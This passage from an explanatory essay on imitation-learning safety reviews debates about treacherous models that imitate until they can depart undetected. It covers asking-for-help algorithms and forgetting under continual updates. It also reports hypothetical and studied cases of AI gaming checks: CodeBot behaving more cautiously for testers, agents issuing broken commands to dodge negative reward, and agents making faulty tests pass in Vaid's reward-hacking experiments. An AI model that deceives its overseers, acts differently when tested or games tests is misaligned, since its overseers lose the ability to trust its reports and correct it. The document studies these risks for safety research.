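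Christiano answered that part of a computation can be longer than the program that produces it. For example, a short program can calculate the first billion digits of π and then use them, whereas a program with those digits written out would be enormous. Similarly, a short program might search for a good model of the person and then run whatever it finds. Cohen could reply that an honest program might use the same search and leave out the treachery. Christiano thought the whole question depended on whether this is possible. If it always is, engineers could use the simplest model that fits and wouldn't need an imitator that asks questions. Cohen said this was the most likely situation, and that work on the problem was for the case where it didn't hold.

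Kosoy suggested one way a treacherous program could save bits. A model that describes a whole world also needs rules for picking out the few events that the imitator observes. If the model contains a planner that looks for imitators worth influencing, the planner's aim helps pick out those events, so the rules can be shorter. Kosoy proposed a different prior, which would penalise the description of the world for its length but the rules mainly for the computation they need. Christiano worried that any remaining flaw in the prior would give such a planner something to exploit. Kosoy thought that most flaws would raise or lower the weight of honest and malign models alike.

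One answer is enough to remove a single heavily weighted model. But Christiano pointed out that a treacherous model 100 bits shorter than the honest one has about 2^100 variants that are no longer than the honest one, since anyone can add bits to a program. These variants increase the number of questions only if the extra bits change when the model departs. If the bits do nothing, all the copies depart at the same moment and one answer removes them all. Nobody has measured the ratio, and no general method can find the shortest program that does a given job.

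### Whether they would depart together

The number of questions the imitator needs could depend heavily on when these departures happen. If 1,000 treacherous models depart at the same ten moments, ten answers can remove them all, but if each departs at a different moment, the imitator may need 1,000 answers.

Cohen expected the models' departures to cluster, because a wrong action influences the world more at some moments than at others. Spreading the departures out would wear down the people who answer the questions, but a model that departed early for that purpose would be caught and gain nothing. Christiano objected that when many models depart at once, the disagreement is almost certain to prompt a question, so competent planners would pick moments when fewer models depart. If there are a billion such models and people will answer only a billion questions, Christiano argued, at least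 one model should manage to do as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

Cohen replied that a model can't avoid triggering a question by waiting for a quiet moment to depart from the others, because the imitator asks whenever a model in its top set does so. Christiano's argument does apply if the operators ration the answers, for instance by raising α.

Evan Hubinger, the main author of the deceptive-alignment argument, asked whether the models might cooperate by imitating perfectly until the true model had dropped out of the top set, then all stop imitating at once. Cohen replied that a low enough α would keep the true model in the set, and that with α too high, it wouldn't take long for the true model to drop out. Another commenter suggested that some planners might prefer another planner's success to their own near-certain failure. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon,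 since a world arranged by one planner would probably contain little that another valued. With α low enough, such cooperation can increase the number of questions but can't get a disastrous act past the true model.

### A true model on the list and a low enough α

Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are that the list must contain the true model and that someone must choose α well. They write that no computer model can match a person exactly. Suppose a driver always pulls over for ambulances, but none of the car's models takes sirens into account. The models may all predict that the driver will keep going, in which case the car won't ask. If the driver takes control and does something every model gave zero probability, all the weights become zero and the update formula breaks down.

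They think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if the closest available model made bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it. Kosoy hoped to handle the problem with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe the parts of the world that a learner can model and leave the rest open. Christiano was fairly uncertain that this would work.

The commenter Koen Holtman illustrated what can happen when α is too high with an example of ten billion equally weighted models. Each wrong model is a planner with its own aim and predicts that the demonstrator will smash the agent with a hammer if the agent misbehaves. The wrong models therefore all imitate until the demonstrator is distracted, then recommend killing the demonstrator.

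With equal weights, the model ranked n has 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. An α of 10^−4 therefore keeps 10,000 models, and the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, so the agent would almost certainly kill the demonstrator. At 10^−11, the agent keeps all ten billion models, and the correct one causes it to ask a question. Holtman accepted that the method works in this example if α is smaller than one divided by the number of models. But lowering α from 10^−4 to 10^−11 also multiplies the theorem's limit s by 10^21, and engineers who don't know the true model's weight can't tell how low α must be.

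Holtman also described what would follow the killing. The agent's questions would go unanswered, and it would record each silence as the demonstrator choosing to do nothing. It would gradually settle on a model of someone who had always intended to be killed. Its predictions would then be accurate, because killing the demonstrator had changed the demonstrator's behavior to match them.

### When asking or waiting does harm

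Comparing whole histories requires the world to react the same way to an action whether a person or a computer takes it. Kosoy noted that these are physically different events, and that a malign model might exploit the difference. The model might also influence the world through the physical side effects of its computation, which no check on the chosen actions would detect. The best remedy Kosoy knew was homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it.

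Kosoy's algorithm and the published imitator both treat a question as harmless, and the imitator carries out the demonstrator's choice in the same step. In practice, answers take time, and many systems may stop and wait at once. Suppose 10,000 cars share one set of models, and 100 operators answer their questions, taking a minute for each. If every car asks once a day at a random time, about seven are waiting for or receiving help at any moment. If a new road sign makes the models disagree everywhere on the same morning, all 10,000 cars stop, and the operators need 100 minutes to answer them all. Sharing the first answer would shorten the queue, but only if the same action is right for every car.

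Christiano listed this kind of correlated stopping among the main open problems. In reply, Kosoy proposed avoiding the situation by starting with a single AI project to research how to organise the world, instead of trillions of robots under human oversight. People could tolerate waiting for answers in a research project. This doesn't help anyone who already operates a fleet. For them, the number of questions that arrive at once may matter more than the total.

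### One network instead of a weighted set

Hubinger first objected that *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* assumed the entire problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian, when real training doesn't let us control what model it produces in that way. Rohin Shah answered that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that might themselves be planners. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became much more enthusiastic about the paper after reading it more closely.

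Another worry is that training a neural network usually means adjusting one network a little at a time until it performs well. Hubinger expected this to find whichever well-performing model is easiest to reach. The process doesn't keep a correct model for comparison, so if the easiest one to reach is treacherous, the existence of a correct one among the possible networks doesn't help.

Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or adding noise to training, to get something like a top set. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and the differences between them seem to shrink as the networks get larger. Cohen agreed that such networks could share errors, and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

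Running many models also takes a lot of computation. Christiano expected efficient systems to run one model most of the time, and estimated that Kosoy's algorithm would multiply the computation needed for each decision by about ε/δ. If that ratio were 1,000, a car would need roughly a thousand times the computing power, even on days when it made no queries.

Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognise when it should ask. The network would practise on artificial worlds, where errors do no harm. A question would earn 0, and a prediction would earn

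$$1-(1-g)\,\max_i\frac{p_i+c}{q_i+c},$$

where p_i is the probability the network gives to outcome i, q_i is the true probability, and g and c are small positive numbers. With g at 0.1 and c at 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving a probability of 0.5 to something that can't happen earns about −45, so the network should predict only when it is almost certain.

Hubinger replied that a deceptive network could earn the same reward during training and behave differently later. Kosoy answered that the network couldn't tell training from deployment if the real world resembled a random draw from the artificial training worlds. Hubinger didn't believe that a useful system could be trained that way, since any access to text from the internet would reveal the difference. They eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in assuming that the real world resembles such a draw, which is a form of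 realizability.

Experiments from 2026 have made only partial progress towards a weighted set of policies. Goel and colleagues, using a moon lander, and Huang and colleagues, in surgical tests, each compared only a few policies, none of which was hiding its intended behaviour.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a method that needs no prior weights, because Bayesian updating is rarely practical in complex environments. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows which action to take. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The goal is to keep this probability almost as high as the mentor's while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of the steps.

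They first prove that this is impossible in general. In their construction, situations are points on a line divided into sections, and the right one of two actions is chosen separately for each section, so a question in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. With the construction's steepness constant set to 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. About 450,000 such actions leave the agent a one-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor is never in danger. As T grows, the agent's chance goes to zero unless it keeps asking on a fixed share of the steps.

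The agent can succeed if it knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. One version of the theorem requires the class to have finite VC dimension, which means that above some number of situations, its policies can't produce every possible pattern of answers. This version also requires the situations to come from a reasonably spread-out distribution. The other version allows an opponent to choose every situation, but requires finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter limit. Even the class of rules "brake if the gap is less than x metres", where x can be any number, doesn't meet this limit, because an opponent can keep choosing gaps close to the boundary.

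The guarantee also assumes local generalization, which means that if the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. The agent learns a default policy from the mentor's answers. Before taking an action this policy proposes, the agent searches the situations where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action. If the nearest one is too far away, the agent asks for help again. The default policy limits how many errors the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much risk each error adds. If the agent makes 50 errors and each adds a risk of at most one in a million, the total added risk is at most one in 20,000.

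The check could also stop a policy that departs from the mentor's behaviour at a chosen moment. A car would pull out in front of a lorry without asking only if the mentor had pulled out in a similar situation. This requires a measure of distance that places a junction with a lorry far from an empty one. Otherwise, the mentor's pulling out at an empty junction could count as a precedent, and the car may pull out in front of the lorry.

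If n numbers describe each situation, the theorem's limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)) as the number of steps T grows. Making that limit ten times smaller takes a million times as many steps for n = 1 and 10^42 times as many for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues' later algorithm for irreversible worlds needs far fewer extra steps. They also prove that any method with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe in every permitted setting already earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

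They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. The agent must also be able to observe everything relevant about its situation. Recordings collected in advance could make many of the questions unnecessary, but their agent starts with none. Without local generalization, one wrong action might be fatal however familiar the situation looked, and they show that no algorithm can then succeed in general without constant help. Their mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation, and answers before the agent has to act.

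## What continued updating can break

An imitator that keeps a list of models responds to a demonstrator's answer to a question only by shifting weight away from the models that predicted the answer badly. A neural network stores all its behaviour in one set of parameters, so correcting it in one situation can also change what it does in others.

Suppose a car brakes with strength w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 on every road and x₂ is 1 only in snow. A driver's correction shows that the car should brake harder by 0.4 in snow. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this adds 0.2 to each of them, so the car now also brakes 0.2 harder on dry roads, where nothing was wrong. In general, if the smallest change raises a linear policy's output by δ in situation x, it changes the output in situation z by

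$$\delta\,\frac{x\cdot z}{x\cdot x}.$$

The more the two situations have in common, the more a correction in one affects the other. Training on a dry-road recording alongside the correction would solve the problem here, because the update could then leave w₁ unchanged and add the full 0.4 to w₂.

### Losing old skills

Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured it on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five tasks in sequence, with 500 demonstrations of each, and scored it out of 100 on each task based on the stages it completed.

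| Task, in order of training | Trained on that task alone | After all five in turn | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

The robot averaged about 99 on the first four tasks just after learning each one, but only 18 on them at the end. Replay prevented this drop by mixing old demonstrations into the new training, with one batch in five drawn from a store of about 100. DAgger gets the same protection by retraining on everything collected so far, but that takes longer as the data grows, which gives engineers who make frequent updates a reason to train on the latest corrections alone.

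Replay may need retuning when the tasks change. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, their earlier replay setting no longer worked, because training on one arm suppressed the outputs for the idle arm. They had to replay more often and favour two-armed demonstrations. They could see the problem because they kept testing the old tasks.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In simulation, large pretrained models forgot much less than small ones when the researchers replayed only 2% of the old data. Without replay, the average success rate on old tasks in one task set fell by about 70 to 75 percentage points. A little retraining quickly restored the lost skills, so the network had kept much of the knowledge behind them. But retraining helps only if someone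 notices the loss before the robot needs the skill. Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated tasks underestimate forgetting, because they resemble each other and may overlap with the models' earlier training data.

A small store of old demonstrations can easily leave out rare behaviour. Suppose 5 of 500 recordings show a driver slowing down for a horse, and engineers keep 20 of the 500 at random. The chance that they keep none of the five is 81%. In that case, if later updates erase the behaviour, a test on the stored recordings won't reveal the loss.

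Language-model agents can lose caution in a similar way. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe as they learned from their own experience, even when that experience was benign. The decline came mainly from experience of carrying out tasks. Adding examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too often. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that models became less safe after training on their own output, even when it contained nothing explicitly harmful, and added a short round of safety training as a remedy. Neither result involves a demonstrator, but a demonstrator's corrections might have the same effect if nearly all of them show how to complete a task.

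### Tests of an earlier version

Developers usually train a model, freeze its parameters, test it and then release it, so the test results describe the model in use until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this arrangement fails once a model learns from its users, because they then interact with a series of models that differ from the one tested.

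Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then updates on whether users accept its suggestions. Over six months, CodeBot might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It might also refuse less. Most users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons and are usually satisfied when CodeBot gives way, so it could learn to give way to the others too. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models.

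The Initiative suggests several responses:

- a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state, with a new test if it goes further;
- detailed logs of what the model learned in deployment;
- separate components for safety behaviour and for learning;
- continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

It says that none of these is fully developed. A drift limit looks especially weak against hidden failures. If an update stops a car from giving way at one kind of junction that accounts for one decision in 100,000, the old and new versions still agree on 99.999% of decisions, so a limit of 1% disagreement would not trigger a new test.

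Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its agent on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company first runs each version through its evaluation suites to check for regressions.

Few robot makers could keep up with that schedule. Even showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in at most 1% of runs takes 300 runs without a failure, or ten hours of testing. With a new version every five hours, two robots would have to run tests day and night. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 200 robots. Software tests can run in parallel, but the number of releases is still a problem. Updating every five hours produces about 1,750 versions a year. If one version in 1,000 had a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of releasing at least one such version within a year would be 83%.

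A quick check before each update may also be a poor predictor of whether the update will help. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that save lessons for later use and found that validation at the time of an update agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. The agents' average performance could improve even when a few sequences of updates led to severe losses.

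The model could learn from continuous testing, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, and may then learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. Engineers can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the tests out of the training data, but the results then apply only to that copy. The Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually be able to inspect a network after each update to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals are intact. Existing methods for this assume that the network doesn't change.

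### Learning from users and teammates

An imitator is reassuring because of the person it copies, but the people it meets in deployment may be quite different from that person. Cursor's agent learns from whether users keep its edits or complain afterwards. A daily.dev summary reports modest gains, including a 3.13% drop in dissatisfied follow-up messages. It also reports that models learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions.

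This example comes from reinforcement learning, not imitation learning, but it is still a warning for designs in which the agent asks for help. If training rewards asking, the number of questions is no longer a measure of how uncertain the agent is.

Agents can also learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

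In some experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. These are the rates for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted code | 33% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
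| Record shows a cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The high cheating rate in new teams came from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved to a second problem, all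 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A warning from an honest teammate worked much better when the cheat had no official approval. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% did if the record called it accepted. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

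The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the agents picked up the cheating from text in their context. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task. The work also leaves open whether a cheat that entered a training set would have a lasting effect. Even so, the results are a reason to control whose actions a deployed agent learns from. In the design by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, only the demonstrator's choices change the models' weights. A system that trains on a shared record needs a similar rule, and labelling a bad example "rejected" may not be enough to stop agents copying it.

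### Copying someone who is still learning

Restricting the agent to the right person raises another problem, because people keep learning too. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents, disagree about whether imitation can reproduce this continued learning.

Their argument began with Wyeth's plan, in which a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under strict rules. An imitator learns to act as the two did together, then takes the person's place, and the process repeats. The plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe.

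Byrnes accepts that a network can copy a person as they are today. But over months people form new concepts and build on them, which changes their brains, while an imitator with fixed parameters can only work from the text in front of it. Byrnes imagines training a language model on data without any linear algebra, then giving it textbooks on the subject. A student could master the textbooks in weeks or months. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that went beyond the books, however many notes it wrote for itself.

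Byrnes also proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A second network is trained on records of AlphaZero improving from beginner to grandmaster, and then has to continue that improvement with its own parameters fixed. Byrnes was confident that it couldn't get far beyond the level of play in those records. Wyeth agreed about this version of the test, but expected future imitators to succeed if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

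If Byrnes is right, developers will have to add a process that keeps changing the parameters. Only part of the agent's training would then be imitation, so the safety argument for pure imitation would no longer cover the agent. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man player learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, but it will soon stop being kind if it then trains to raise its score.

Wyeth answered that the added learning doesn't need a different objective, because better algorithms trained only to match the person could also match the way the person learns. Byrnes objected that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm produces after millions of steps is to run it, and that running it is no longer imitation. In Wyeth's view, imitation could teach the system which learning algorithm to run. Byrnes granted that this could work in principle if engineers already had a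 family of algorithms that included the person's own, which is the realizability assumption again, applied to a way of learning instead of a fixed policy.

Wyeth's answer keeps imitation as the only objective, but it depends on an algorithm that nobody has. It would also give a weaker assurance than copying a person at one moment, since trustworthy people can change as they learn. Wyeth acknowledged that imitating someone faithfully for 1,000 years may be hard, because nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be.

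A live demonstrator makes some of this easier, because the imitator can learn from the demonstrator's new answers instead of having to predict what the demonstrator will learn next year. Byrnes's objection about safety then applies only if the updates also reward something other than agreement with the demonstrator, as Cursor's do. But the imitator can still learn only what the demonstrator can show it, and the demonstrator has to stay available.

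### What supervisors gain from updates

Freezing an imitator also has drawbacks. A frozen CodeBot would repeat a mistake even after a user had corrected it a hundred times, and it would lack information about software released since its training. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* notes that when a rule changes, rejecting an update can preserve the obsolete rule, while accepting it can damage abilities that still work.

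Learning in deployment can also give supervisors more to inspect. If an agent saves its lessons as written notes, people or monitoring programs can read them and delete a bad one. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from a network's parameters, but engineers who keep every version of the network can restore an earlier one or compare versions to find the update that introduced a fault. A record of the demonstrator's corrections also shows where the imitator has needed help.

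While engineers test an update, the known fault keeps occurring. In the earlier car fleet example, the fault appeared five times a day and drivers took over too late in 5% of cases, so an extra week of testing would mean 35 more occurrences and, on average, about two late takeovers. Releasing the update immediately would avoid those but expose every car to any new fault it contained. Engineers could try the update on a small part of the fleet first, but a rare new fault would then have fewer chances to appear, and the other cars would keep the old fault for longer.
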